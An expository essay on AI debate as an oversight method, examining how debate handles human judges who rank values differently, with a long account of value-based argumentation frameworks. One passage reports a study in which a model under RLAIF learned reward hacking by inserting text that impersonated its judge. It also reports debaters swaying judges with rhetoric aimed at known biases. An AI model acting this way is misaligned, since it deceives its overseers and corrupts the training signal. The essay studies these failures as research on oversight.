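# AI debate as an oversight method when human judges rank values differently

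## How AI debate works and what it assumes about its judges

Debate is a method for overseeing AI in which two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question and a judge, usually a person, decides who wins. The verdict becomes a training signal that makes winning behaviour more likely. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, a problem researchers call scalable oversight.

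The theory behind debate describes a single judge. Where it allows for several, it treats the differences between them as mistakes that a better procedure could remove. But people would want to ask a very capable system many questions whose answers depend partly on their values, such as how much property to risk to protect life or how much liberty to give up for fairness. Two judges can agree on every fact in such a case, follow the arguments equally well, and still pick different winners.

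### Why people need help to judge AI outputs

Developers commonly train AI systems on human feedback. People compare outputs, and training rewards the system for producing the kind they prefer. This works as long as people can recognise a good output. People can label photographs, so a system can learn by copying their labels. They can't control a simulated robot's joints well enough to make it do a backflip, but they can see whether it did one, so they can still supply the reward. According to Irving and colleagues, problems arise when people cannot assess an answer even after reading it, because the reasoning is too hard to follow or the flaw is too subtle to spot.

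A second system could help the judge by pointing out flaws in an answer. But an alleged flaw may not be real, and the judge may be no better at assessing the criticism than the original answer. So somebody has to criticise the criticism, and so on. Debate turns this regress into a game that continues until the remaining dispute is small enough for a person to settle.

### The game and its central claim

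The basic version runs as follows.

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be identical.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the transcript and picks a winner.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (the game is zero-sum), so training pushes each to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge follows an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Neither debater is required to defend a falsehood. The two debaters can be copies of the same model. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expect another model, trained to predict human verdicts, to judge most of the debates. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate. Its answers still reflect whatever the judges rewarded, which can help or harm users who never saw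 a debate.

Debate depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a liar can expect to lose to an opponent who exposes the lie, and the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues do not claim to have proved this about people. Whether it holds for a given kind of question and judge has to be tested by experiment.

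"AI safety via debate" illustrates the method with the question of where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska. The other, Bob, answers Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice cannot rebut this, Bob wins.

This debate covers a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. Neither debater mentioned that Bali's beaches are nicer, that Alaska is pleasant in summer, or that Hawaii is warm and in the United States. The judge can still put some trust in the verdict, because the debaters chose the path. If Alice had seen a better objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it. If Bob had expected to lose with Bali, he would have named somewhere else. When both debaters are strong, the result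 of the path they chose is evidence about the whole tree. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. A novice cannot evaluate a professional's opening move but can count the score at the end, and one game between strong players is good evidence about the opening. The argument also depends on strict rules. A debater who abandons an answer midway loses, and refuting one of the opponent's points is enough to win, even if the opponent made several.

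An analogy with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, shows what the game can decide. The analogy replaces the human judge with a fixed algorithm H that outputs 1 or 0 and runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Working alone on a question q, H can decide only the problems in the class P. If one system may supply a supporting statement x, the answer is yes when ∃x H(q, x) = 1, which gives the class NP, problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. If an opponent may then reply with y, Alice wins when she has a statement that survives every possible reply, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. Each further round adds a quantifier. With polynomially many rounds the game reaches PSPACE, the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.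 For every problem in PSPACE, there is some polynomial-time judge under which optimal play gives the right answer.

Counting the prime numbers below a huge number shows how such a weak judge can be enough. Alice states the totals for the whole range and for its lower half. If she is lying about the whole, she must be lying about one of the halves, and Bob says which. They repeat this with that half until a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

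Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy, since no real system plays optimally. They ran one small test of the game, in which the debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit and revealed its pixels one at a time. The judge, an image classifier trained beforehand and then left unchanged, saw only those pixels. With six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater chose the six pixels between them, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

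In both the theorem and the experiment, the judge H is a single function. If two judges, H₁ and H₂, score some final positions differently, ∃x ∀y H₁(q, x, y) can be true while ∃x ∀y H₂(q, x, y) is false.

### Three ways in which judges differ

The holiday question is, on its face, a question of preference. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) makes this much clearer in its retelling of the example. One debater objects that Bali is far too hot, and the other answers that the judge prefers too hot to too cold. That answer would be false for a judge who would rather be cold, and Alaska may well win with that judge even if nobody has made a mistake about passports or the weather. The example causes no difficulty because the judge is also the traveller, but it becomes harder when two people have to take the holiday together.

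Judges of the same debate can disagree for three reasons: they have different information, one of them makes an error, or they rank values differently.

Debate is meant to remove differences in what judges know. If one judge knows about expedited passports and the other does not, the debater whose case the fact helps will mention it, and then both judges will know.

Judges' errors are harder to remove. Irving and colleagues worry most about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested 369 people on detective puzzles. Needless jargon and other rhetoric aimed at known biases moved their verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. Judges may also start with opposed beliefs, which *Humans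 Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) simulates by assigning prior beliefs to model judges.

Several proposed remedies for judges' errors rely on combining many judgments. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote of randomly chosen judges. Irving and Askell cite Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority of independent judges is more reliable than any one of them if each is more likely to be right than wrong, and less reliable if each is more likely to be wrong. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect random errors to average out over training and worry only about systematic ones.

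None of this resolves a difference in how judges rank values. Suppose the two travellers accept every factual statement in the transcript and reason without error, but one ranks comfort above cost and the other does the reverse. They may still disagree, however many more facts they learn about Bali. A majority vote among many such travellers shows which ranking is more common on the panel, not which is correct. The jury theorem does not apply, because it assumes that one answer is right independently of the voters. The same problem arises, with higher stakes, when judges rank life, property, liberty or fairness differently. Value-based argumentation, a formal theory in which an argument's force depends on such a ranking, models these differences directly.

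A verdict alone does not show whether the judge lacked a fact, made an error or ranked values differently. A rough test is to supply the missing fact and point out the error. If the verdict does not change, a difference in ranking is the more likely explanation, though a stubborn enough bias would produce the same result.

### How the early work set values aside

The founders of debate knew about this difficulty and postponed it. Irving and Askell write mainly about aligning an AI system with one individual because "the problem is already hard for a single person", though they add that the group case matters too. They aim for the answers people would give in reflective equilibrium, a term from philosophy for the judgments a person would reach with full knowledge, unlimited time and no biases. They expect people and cultures to still disagree even then.

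Irving and Askell propose that the system notice such disagreements and then either choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or do nothing and leave the matter to further human deliberation. This is a sensible default, but some decisions can't wait. Irving and Askell give the example of a car whose brakes have failed, where someone has to swerve left or right at once. Waiting also favors some values over others, as when delaying approval of a risky treatment temporarily favors those who rank caution above the chance of saving a patient.

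In a 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue over which it is. Each player may reveal one pixel to the judge, who sees nothing else of the photograph. In informal play, the honest player usually won. They concede that one can believe in debate for cats and dogs and doubt it for complex moral questions, and they ask whether argument will move people away from "initially wrong moral sentiments". This wording treats moral disagreement as an error, with a right answer that the judge has not reached yet. Some moral disagreements are surely like that, but the question of how to correct the judge does not arise in this form when two considered rankings of values conflict.

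Richard Ngo's *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021), posted on LessWrong, a forum used by AI safety researchers, defended the method with the comparison to Go. Charlie Steiner put the doubt more sharply in a comment, replying that debate fails for moral arguments because they are unlike Go. He argued that in Go everyone knows the rules and how to score the final board, and only the search is beyond human ability. A search for moral arguments that win over human judges will also find arguments that trick them. Rafael Harth suggested training the debaters only on physics and mathematics, with the eventual aim of asking them for a provably secure way to align AI. Steiner objected that "asking something to define 'alignment' is a moral question".

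Steiner's first objection concerns a conflict within a person, between how people judge arguments and how they would want to judge them. Disagreement between people is a separate problem, and it would remain even if no trick could fool the judges. Steiner's reply to Harth bears more directly on how judges rank values. He argued that restricting debate to facts reduces the number of value questions, perhaps greatly, but someone still has to define what an aligned system is supposed to do, and many factual questions depend on that definition. He thought that debate might be able to check whether a given system meets a definition people had already chosen, though he was not sure.

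Ngo points out that avoiding existential disasters only requires reasoning good enough to detect catastrophes, which should be easier than finding the truth about every subtle question. Judges who rank values very differently can presumably agree that a catastrophe should be avoided, so their differences may matter less for the worst outcomes than for everyday choices that trade one value against another.

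### Debate research up to 2026

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one assigned answer and the judge may question it. Early results were mixed, according to the summary in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped when skilled people debated, but not when the language model GPT-4 did. Khan and colleagues (2024) found gains when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found less clear results without that hidden information.

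Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest when to expect a benefit from debate. Comparing debate with a consultant that must defend an answer it would not endorse makes debate look better than it should, so they use open consultancy, in which the AI defends its own answer. Their debates add a critic that may agree or disagree. They tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on programming problems and logic puzzles. Debate improved the judge's labelling of answers as right or wrong in three pairings and made no difference in two. It helped where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In one of the pairings where debate made no difference, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts reviewed from consultancy,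 but in only 16–31% when a critic was present. With only five pairings, this explanation is still a hypothesis, and nobody can verify that both conditions hold for a question on which competent judges disagree about the right answer.

Buhl and colleagues use a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, to set out what would have to be true for debate training to keep an AI research assistant honest. They limit the assistant to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and exclude questions that involve value judgements. The human judgment in their scheme may be an average over several people or a sample of them. This is reasonable if judges err at random, but if they rank values differently, it amounts to deciding whose values count. Even with the assistant's questions limited in this way, Buhl and colleagues do not consider the overall argument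 strong with current techniques.

In their 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues used debate to train a model instead of only judging finished debates. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model supplies the reward. A persistent problem with this method is reward hacking, where the trained model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues trained one model on competition-style mathematics under a weaker judge that they never updated. Without a critic, the model began inserting text that impersonated the judge, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each solution, accuracy peaked about two percentage points higher and stayed near its peak. The critic needed a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, it wrote at length and won almost every time because the judge favoured long answers.

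Kenton and colleagues warn that debate may work differently on tasks involving value judgments, because without an objective answer a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones. Their reward rule gives a second reason for caution. They sample the judge eight times on each debate and reward each side with its share of the votes, so six votes for the solver give it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In mathematics the final answer is either right or wrong, so a split vote means some votes are mistaken, and averaging reduces the effect of those errors. Eight people who rank values differently could produce the same 0.75 without anyone being mistaken, and training would then favour whatever persuades the most of them.

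## Arguments whose force depends on a ranking of values

One person wants to raise income tax to promote social equality, and another wants to keep it low to reward enterprise. They may agree that higher taxes would make society more equal, that lower taxes would encourage enterprise, and that both results would be good. Neither gives way, because they disagree about whether equality or enterprise is more important. Trevor Bench-Capon (2002) uses this dispute in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* to introduce a theory in which one argument can attack another without defeating it.

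The idea comes from Chaïm Perelman, a philosopher of law who studied how people persuade one another when neither side can prove its case. Bench-Capon (2003), in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, quotes his view that when people oppose each other over a decision, "it is not because they commit some error of logic or calculation". They disagree about which rule applies, which ends to consider, what their values mean and how to interpret the facts. Perelman held that a speaker always addresses an audience, and that audiences rank values differently. In court, both sides may offer sound arguments, and the judge still has to prefer one. Perelman thought the judge would look to the values the legislature wanted to protect. A judge in an AI debate usually has no such guide. Irving and colleagues suggest instructing the judge to pick the debater who said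 the most useful true thing, but that instruction doesn't settle how to rank equality against enterprise.

### Dung's framework

Bench-Capon built on a theory that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. Dung leaves out the content of arguments and keeps only the conflicts between them. His argumentation framework is a pair ⟨AR, attacks⟩, where AR is a set of arguments and attacks(A, B) means that A attacks B. It is easy to draw as dots joined by arrows. Four definitions then determine which arguments a person can reasonably hold together:

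- A set S is conflict-free if no argument in S attacks an argument in S.
- An argument A is acceptable with respect to S if, for every argument that attacks A, some argument in S attacks that attacker.
- S is admissible if it is conflict-free and every argument in it is acceptable with respect to S.
- S is a preferred extension, or accepted set, if it is admissible and no larger admissible set contains it.

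An admissible set is a consistent set of arguments with an answer to every attack on it. An accepted set is an admissible set that would stop being admissible if any more arguments were added.

The two arguments in the tax dispute, Raise and Cut, attack each other because the government cannot do both. The set {Raise} is admissible because Raise attacks its only attacker, and {Cut} is admissible for the same reason. The set {Raise, Cut} is not conflict-free. So there are two accepted sets, and Dung's theory gives no reason to choose between them. *Value-based Argumentation*, a later book chapter, presents values as a way to supply such a reason.

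Raise and Cut form a cycle of even length, which amounts to a dilemma, while a cycle of odd length is more like a paradox. Suppose A attacks B, B attacks C, and C attacks A. Anyone who accepts A must reject B, but B is the only argument that attacks C, so A is left with no defense against C. The same reasoning rules out B and C, so the only accepted set is the empty one.

For disputed facts, two accepted sets of arguments are often the right result, because people can find out which is correct. But no observation would settle whether equality matters more than enterprise. Jeromela (2019) notes in *Semi-Abstract Value-Based Argumentation Framework* that Dung saw that some arguments need to be stronger than others and listed this as future work.

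### Attack and defeat

A value-based argumentation framework adds three things to Dung's pair: a set of values V, a function val that maps each argument to the value it promotes, and a set of audiences, one for each possible ranking of V. In AI debate, the audience is the judge. Here val(Raise) is equality and val(Cut) is enterprise.

Argument A defeats argument B for a given audience if and only if A attacks B and the audience does not prefer val(B) to val(A). An argument can therefore survive an attack either because another argument defeats the attacker, as in Dung's theory, or because the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. An attack always succeeds when both arguments promote the same value or when the audience has no preference between their values. Dung's other definitions carry over with "defeats" in place of "attacks".

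A judge who ranks equality first accepts only Raise, because Raise's attack on Cut succeeds and Cut's attack on Raise fails. A judge who ranks enterprise first accepts only Cut. Bench-Capon assumes throughout that judges, like these two, have the same arguments and agree on which attacks which, so the theory suits judges who share the facts and differ only in their values.

Each side was supposed to be able to grant the other's argument, but this result seems to leave that out. Raise and Cut are competing proposals, and nobody can adopt both, so a concession needs a different kind of argument. Let Cost be the argument that higher taxes would discourage enterprise. Cost attacks Raise, but Raise does not attack Cost, because a wish for equality is no reason to doubt how firms will react. A judge who ranks equality first accepts both Raise and Cost. Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2007), in *Audiences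 in argumentation frameworks*, read such a set as "even though y, I will accept x". To work out what the judge should do, they consider only effective arguments, meaning accepted arguments none of whose attacks fail. Raise is effective for this judge, but Cost is not, because its attack on Raise fails.

*Repairing Preference-Based Argumentation Frameworks* objects that letting attacks on stronger arguments fail gives unintended results, both in Bench-Capon's framework and in two related ones. An accepted set can then contain both an argument and its attacker, which can look like a contradiction. This is harmless when one argument recommends an action and the other points out a drawback of that action, but it would be much worse if a judge could accept two contradictory statements of fact.

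Bench-Capon prevents this by giving every factual argument a special value, fact, which all audiences must rank above everything else. Two factual arguments have the same value, so an attack by one on the other always succeeds. If good evidence showed that firms barely react to income tax, an argument from that evidence would defeat Cost for every judge, including those who care most about enterprise. Bench-Capon considers it wishful thinking to rank a value above a fact.

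### Finding the accepted set for one ranking

Once the ranking is known, a short procedure gives the accepted set:

1. Delete every attack that fails under the ranking.
2. Accept every argument that nothing defeats.
3. Remove every argument that an accepted argument defeats.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the remaining arguments until none are left.

A third proposal shows why the repetition matters. Let Grants be the argument that the government should pay grants to new firms because this would help enterprise. Cut attacks Grants because a tax cut would remove the revenue that would fund them. Grants does not attack Cut, since it contains no reason against a tax cut.

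When Raise, Cut and Grants are the only arguments and the judge ranks equality first, nothing defeats Raise, so the procedure accepts it in the first round and removes Cut. Nothing is then left to defeat Grants, so the procedure accepts it in the second round, and the accepted set is {Raise, Grants}. If the judge instead ranks enterprise first, the procedure accepts Cut in the first round. Cut defeats Raise, which promotes a lower-ranked value, and Grants, which promotes the same value as Cut, so the accepted set is {Cut}.

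So the judge who cares more about enterprise rejects an enterprise argument that the other judge accepts. A judge's view of an argument depends on the argument's value, and also on how the judge's ranking affects the arguments that attack it and the arguments that attack those.

Bench-Capon proves that the accepted set for a ranking is unique and non-empty if no cycle of attacks lies within a single value. In the proof, any cycle with at least two values must include an attack by an argument with the value that the judge ranks lowest in the cycle on an argument with a higher-ranked value. This attack fails, so step 1 deletes it and breaks the cycle.

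With all the cycles broken, at least one argument must be undefeated. Otherwise one could keep moving back from each argument to one that defeats it and, since there are finitely many arguments, eventually return to one already visited, which would be a cycle. The same reasoning applies to the arguments that remain after each round, so there is always at least one to accept. Each step is also forced, because any accepted set must contain the undefeated arguments and so cannot contain the arguments they defeat. The procedure is fast, since the number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of arguments and attacks.

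The proof depends on both conditions. One is that the ranking is complete, meaning that the judge prefers one of any two values to the other. If the judge has no preference between equality and enterprise, Raise and Cut defeat each other, and there are two accepted sets, as in Dung's theory.

The ban on cycles within a single value is harder to defend. Bench-Capon regards such a cycle as a sign of faulty reasoning. He thinks people should resolve a dilemma before they build practical arguments on it, and should avoid paradoxes altogether. That seems too strict. A hospital may be able to afford only one of two treatments that would each save lives. The arguments for the two treatments attack each other and both promote life, so no ranking of values will help the hospital choose. Bench-Capon does allow cycles between disputed facts, such as two contradictory forecasts. Each way of settling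 the dispute then produces an accepted set of arguments, and a person who doesn't want to be persuaded can settle it whichever way suits them.

### Objectively acceptable, subjectively acceptable and indefensible

The procedure works for one judge at a time. To compare judges, one can run it for every possible ranking and sort the arguments by the results. Bench-Capon and colleagues define three statuses:

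- An argument is objectively acceptable if it is in the accepted set under every ranking.
- It is subjectively acceptable if it is in the accepted set under some rankings but not all.
- It is indefensible if it is in the accepted set under no ranking.

Bench-Capon's 2003 definition of "subjectively acceptable" required only that some audience accept the argument, so it also included objectively acceptable arguments. The 2007 definition is more useful for studying disagreement because it covers exactly the arguments whose acceptability depends on how the audience ranks values.

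Two more arguments complete the tax example. Flat proposes to charge every household the same amount, on the ground that equal contributions promote equality. Burden replies that the same charge takes a larger share of a poor household's income and so makes society less equal. Burden attacks Flat, and both concern equality. With all six arguments in play, the two possible rankings give these results:

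| Argument | Value | Equality ranked first | Enterprise ranked first | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise | equality | accepted | rejected | subjectively acceptable |
| Cut | enterprise | rejected | accepted | subjectively acceptable |
| Grants | enterprise | accepted | rejected | subjectively acceptable |
| Cost | enterprise | accepted | accepted | objectively acceptable |
| Burden | equality | accepted | accepted | objectively acceptable |
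| Flat | equality | rejected | rejected | indefensible |

Flat fails because Burden attacks it and promotes the same value, and nothing attacks Burden. A judge cannot save Flat by caring more about equality, since that strengthens Burden just as much. Cost and Burden are objectively acceptable because nothing attacks them. More surprisingly, some arguments are objectively acceptable even when they are attacked, which is the main result of Bench-Capon's 2002 paper.

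Whether an argument is objectively acceptable depends on which arguments people have made so far, so an objectively acceptable argument can still be false. If someone found a good reply to Burden, Burden could lose its status and Flat could become defensible. Bench-Capon advises disputants on where to add an argument when they dislike the status of an existing one.

Checking every ranking can be slow. Two values have two rankings, three have six, and five have 120. Bench-Capon and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given argument is acceptable under at least one ranking is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. Deciding whether it is acceptable under every ranking is about as hard. Bench-Capon is not very worried by this, because many political and moral disputes involve only two or three values. The open-ended questions people may want to ask advanced AI systems could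 involve more.

### More than one value per argument

The function val gives each argument exactly one value, but real arguments often appeal to several. Suppose the tax rise would pay for schools, and the schools would produce more people able to start firms. Raise then promotes enterprise as well as equality. The defeat rule compares only one value with one other, so it does not determine whether Cut should still defeat Raise for a judge who ranks enterprise first.

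Kaci and van der Torre (2008), in *Preference-based argumentation*, allow an argument to promote several values, or none. Each value now has a set of arguments that promote it, so a preference for enterprise over equality has to compare two sets. They consider three ways to read it:

- Every enterprise argument outranks every equality argument.
- At least one enterprise argument outranks every equality argument.
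- Every enterprise argument outranks at least one equality argument.

If Raise and Cut are the only arguments and Raise is now in both sets, a reading that covers every enterprise argument would require Raise to outrank itself, which is impossible. The reading that requires only at least one enterprise argument makes Cut outrank Raise. Cut therefore still defeats Raise for this judge, and Raise gets no credit for its contribution to enterprise. The extension can express this case, but most people would probably want the schools to count for something.

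The method also needs a default for values that the stated preferences do not rank. In one of Kaci and van der Torre's examples, a person prefers the value of argument A to that of argument B and has said nothing about the value of argument C, while B and C attack each other. An optimistic default ranks C as high as the stated preference allows, so C defeats B and the person accepts A and C. A pessimistic default ranks C as low as possible, so B and C defeat each other and only A is safe to accept.

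Kaci and van der Torre study one audience at a time and drop the notions of objective and subjective acceptability. They also point out that Bench-Capon's definition of objective acceptability leaves out people who rank two values equally or cannot compare them. This gap matters for a panel of judges, since some of them will surely be undecided.

### Degrees of importance

A ranking gives the order of values but not how much more one matters than another. If a judge ranks equality above enterprise, every equality argument withstands every enterprise argument, even when the gain in equality is tiny and the damage to enterprise is huge. Few people rank their values this strictly. Someone may generally put equality first and still refuse to bankrupt half the country's firms for a tiny reduction in inequality.

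Bench-Capon and colleagues state that a value is a social or personal good, not a measure of an argument's strength. They compare their approach with Anthony Hunter's, which gives each audience a weighted list of outcomes it wants. Hunter uses these weights to calculate how strongly an argument will resonate with the audience, and gives longer arguments lower scores. Bench-Capon and colleagues reply that separate weights let people be inconsistent in a way that a ranking of values does not. For example, someone who cares about relieving poverty should give weight to both distributing food and distributing money, since both can relieve it.

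They make a similar point against frameworks that rank the arguments directly. Such a framework can represent any pattern of preferences, even an unexplained one, so a judge could prefer equality in one exchange and enterprise in the next. In a value-based framework, a judge who dismisses one enterprise argument because equality matters more cannot then use another enterprise argument to defeat an equality argument.

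These replies show why a ranking is useful, but they do not answer the complaint about amounts. Dividing the values more finely partly addresses it. For example, "avoiding mass bankruptcy" could rank above equality and "modest encouragement of enterprise" below it. Bench-Capon and colleagues do something similar in a medical example, separating one person's life and wealth from another's. However, finer divisions create more rankings to check, and usually fewer conclusions hold under all of them. Bench-Capon notes that an argument under attack can be objectively acceptable only if there are fewer values than arguments, because otherwise some audience can always rank the attacker's value high enough for the attack to succeed.

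The ranking could also depend on the circumstances. *Abstract Argumentation with Conditional Preferences* (Bernreiter, Dvořák and Woltran, 2022) allows each set of arguments to have its own preference relation. A judge could then rank equality above enterprise in general, but reverse the order when the position under consideration includes an argument about economic collapse. Bernreiter and colleagues show that their formalism can represent value-based frameworks, but it is more complex, and someone still has to specify all the conditional rankings.

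### Arguing about the ranking itself

The basic framework takes the ranking as given before anyone starts to argue. But the philosopher John Searle, in a passage that Bench-Capon and colleagues quote, writes that ordered preferences "are typically products of practical reason" and so cannot be its starting point. Many people could not readily rank equality and enterprise in the abstract. They would want to know what was at stake, and they might change their minds after hearing a good case.

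Modgil (2009), in *Reasoning about preferences in argumentation frameworks*, responds by making preferences part of the argument. In an extended argumentation framework, the claim that one argument is preferable to another is itself an argument, and it attacks the less preferred argument's attack on the other. Dunne, Modgil and Bench-Capon, in *Computation in Extended Argumentation Frameworks*, describe this as adding a relation between arguments and attacks to Dung's pair. The argument "equality matters more than enterprise" would attack Cut's attack on Raise and, if it succeeds, Cut's attack fails. The opposite claim would attack Raise's attack on Cut.

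People can then argue about these claims like any others. One person might say that equality matters more because those who start with nothing cannot use a free market, and another might attack that reason. Modgil and Bench-Capon, in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, express value-based frameworks in this form, including arguments about the values and their order. They also show how to rewrite the result as an ordinary Dung framework, so existing methods for computing accepted sets still apply.

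This is closer to how people discuss values, and it lets a debater challenge a judge's ranking openly. But it does not guarantee agreement. If the two claims about equality and enterprise attack each other and nothing defeats either one, there are again two accepted sets. The disagreement is now about the ranking instead of taxes, which may at least help the two sides see what they disagree about.

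Judges can also disagree about how an argument relates to a value. They may agree that fairness comes first but disagree about whether a flat charge is fair. *Arguments about Values* (Verheij, 2013) proposes modelling such disputes in DefLog, a formal language in which people can argue about whether accepting an argument would promote or demote a value. Some of these disputes are factual, such as whether lower taxes encourage enterprise. Others are about what the value means, and more facts may not settle them.

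### Rankings that form during a dialogue

Bench-Capon and colleagues answer Searle in another way, by describing how a person could arrive at a ranking during a discussion. The person first sorts the arguments into those they want to accept, those they want to reject and those they would accept if necessary. A dialogue between a proponent and an opponent then tests whether any ranking supports these choices.

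The proponent first has to make the wanted arguments compatible with one another, if necessary by stating preferences under which the attacks between them fail. The opponent then looks for an argument that defeats one of them and that the proponent's set does not defeat in return. The proponent has four possible answers and tries them in this order:

1. Add an optional argument that is sure to defeat the attacker and does not conflict with the rest of the set.
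2. State that the attacked argument's value ranks above the attacker's.
3. Add a compatible optional argument and state a preference that ensures it defeats the attacker.
4. Add an optional argument that does conflict with the set, and state enough preferences to make the conflict harmless.

To keep as many options open as possible, the proponent prefers to answer an attack by adding an argument, if that is enough. The new argument may need defending later, but a stated preference binds the proponent for the rest of the dialogue. The stated preferences must never form a circle. If the opponent runs out of attacks, the proponent's set of arguments is what Bench-Capon and colleagues call a position, and the stated preferences describe an audience that can hold it. They prove that the proponent can win exactly when such a position exists.

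Suppose a person wants to accept Raise. The opponent cannot use Cut, because Raise attacks it in return, but can use Cost. If the person knows that the tax rise exempts small firms, which are the firms Cost is about, this fact may defeat Cost without any statement about values. Otherwise the person has to say that equality ranks above enterprise. They may not have considered this before, and they now know that their support for the tax rise commits them to it. The resulting ranking can be partial, because the person doesn't have to rank liberty and property unless they have to choose between them in the dialogue.

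The procedure finds a ranking that fits conclusions the person already wanted. Bench-Capon and colleagues mention a politician who rules out every argument for higher taxes because a tax rise would cost votes, and builds a programme around that constraint. The politician will leave the dialogue with a consistent ranking, but one determined by votes. Consistency limits this rationalisation, since a preference that saves one argument may defeat another. Still, a judge's verdict and the ranking behind it can form together, so a ranking inferred from the verdict afterwards may not be one the judge held before the debate.

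## Conclusions that hold under every ranking

Sometimes nobody, not even the judge, knows how the judge ranks the values at stake, so conclusions that hold under every ranking are useful. Unattacked arguments always hold, and so do some attacked ones.

The standard example is a case discussed by the legal philosophers Jules Coleman and George Christie. Hal, who has diabetes, loses his insulin in an accident that is not his fault. Before he falls into a coma, he rushes to the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. She is out, so he goes in and uses some of her insulin. Was he justified, and does he owe her compensation?

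### A cycle of three attacks

Dunne and Bench-Capon, in *Complexity in Value-Based Argument Systems*, model this dispute with four arguments, three of which form a cycle:

- Take: Hal may take the insulin because he will die without it. This promotes life.
- Owner: Hal must not take the insulin because it belongs to Carla. This promotes property.
- Replace: Hal must replace the insulin once the emergency is over. This also promotes property.

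Owner attacks Take. Replace attacks Owner because Hal can respect Carla's property by replacing the insulin he used. Take attacks Replace because, following Christie, Hal would have been right to save his life even if he could never replace the insulin, so he cannot have a strict duty to replace it. This last attack is debatable, since a person can be right to take something and still owe the owner for it.

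If the judge ranks life first, Owner's attack on Take fails, so the judge accepts Take. Take defeats Replace, so nothing defeats Owner, and the accepted set is {Take, Owner}. This judge thinks Hal may take the insulin even though it is Carla's.

If a judge instead ranks property first, Take's attack on Replace fails, so the judge accepts Replace. Replace defeats Owner, the only argument against Take, so the accepted set is {Take, Replace}. Both judges therefore accept Take, the first because life outweighs property and the second because replacing the insulin answers the objection about property.

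The proof works for any cycle of three attacks in which two arguments share a value and the third has a different one. Let x be the third argument, and suppose that x attacks y, y attacks z, and z attacks x. If the judge ranks x's value higher, z's attack on x fails. If the judge ranks it lower, x's attack on y fails, so y defeats z, and z can no longer defeat x. The judge accepts x in both cases, so x is objectively acceptable. The other two arguments are only subjectively acceptable, because the judge accepts z in the first case and y in the second.

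The proof requires the judge to prefer one value to the other. If a judge ranks life and property equally, all three attacks succeed and no argument is accepted, as in any cycle of three arguments without values. Such a judge has no grounds to accept Take, even though it holds under every strict ranking.

### The rule for two values

Bench-Capon extends this result to longer cycles by dividing them into chains. A chain is an unbroken run of arguments with the same value, each attacking the next. In the cycle above, Replace and Owner form a chain of two, and Take forms a chain of one. In a cycle with exactly two values, the odd-numbered arguments of a chain are objectively acceptable if the chain before it has an even number of arguments.

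To see why, suppose a chain P has an even number of arguments, and its last argument attacks the first argument of a chain Q. If the judge ranks Q's value higher, this attack fails, and the judge accepts Q's first argument. If the judge ranks P's value higher, the attack on P's first argument fails. The judge then accepts P's odd-numbered arguments and rejects its even-numbered ones, including the last, so nothing is left to defeat Q's first argument. Under both rankings, the judge accepts Q's odd-numbered arguments and rejects its even-numbered ones. If P had an odd number of arguments, its last argument would survive when P's value ranked higher, and the result for Q would depend on the ranking.

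Every odd cycle with exactly two values contains at least one objectively acceptable argument. The cycle divides into chains of consecutive arguments that share a value, and because the chains alternate between the two values, there is an even number of them. If every chain had an odd length, the cycle's length would be even, so at least one chain has an even length. The first argument of the chain after it holds under both rankings. An even cycle may contain no objectively acceptable argument. In a cycle of four where two life arguments precede two property arguments, two of the arguments are objectively acceptable and the other two are indefensible. But if the values alternate, or three of the four arguments share a value, whether each argument is accepted depends on the ranking.

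In general, an argument in a two-value framework is objectively acceptable if it is an odd-numbered member of a chain preceded only by even chains. An unattacked chain counts as preceded by an even chain of length zero. Bench-Capon needs extra conventions for arguments with several attackers. Since there are only two rankings, it is usually easier to find the accepted set under each. This rule is more useful for working out where a new argument would make a difference.

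Suppose someone wants to overturn Take and can add one argument that nobody will answer. A new life argument against Take would make it indefensible. A new property argument against Take would make its acceptance depend on the ranking. So would a new property argument against Replace, because Owner would then survive. A new life argument against Replace would not affect Take, because Owner can't defeat Take if life ranks higher, and the new argument can't defeat Replace if property ranks higher.

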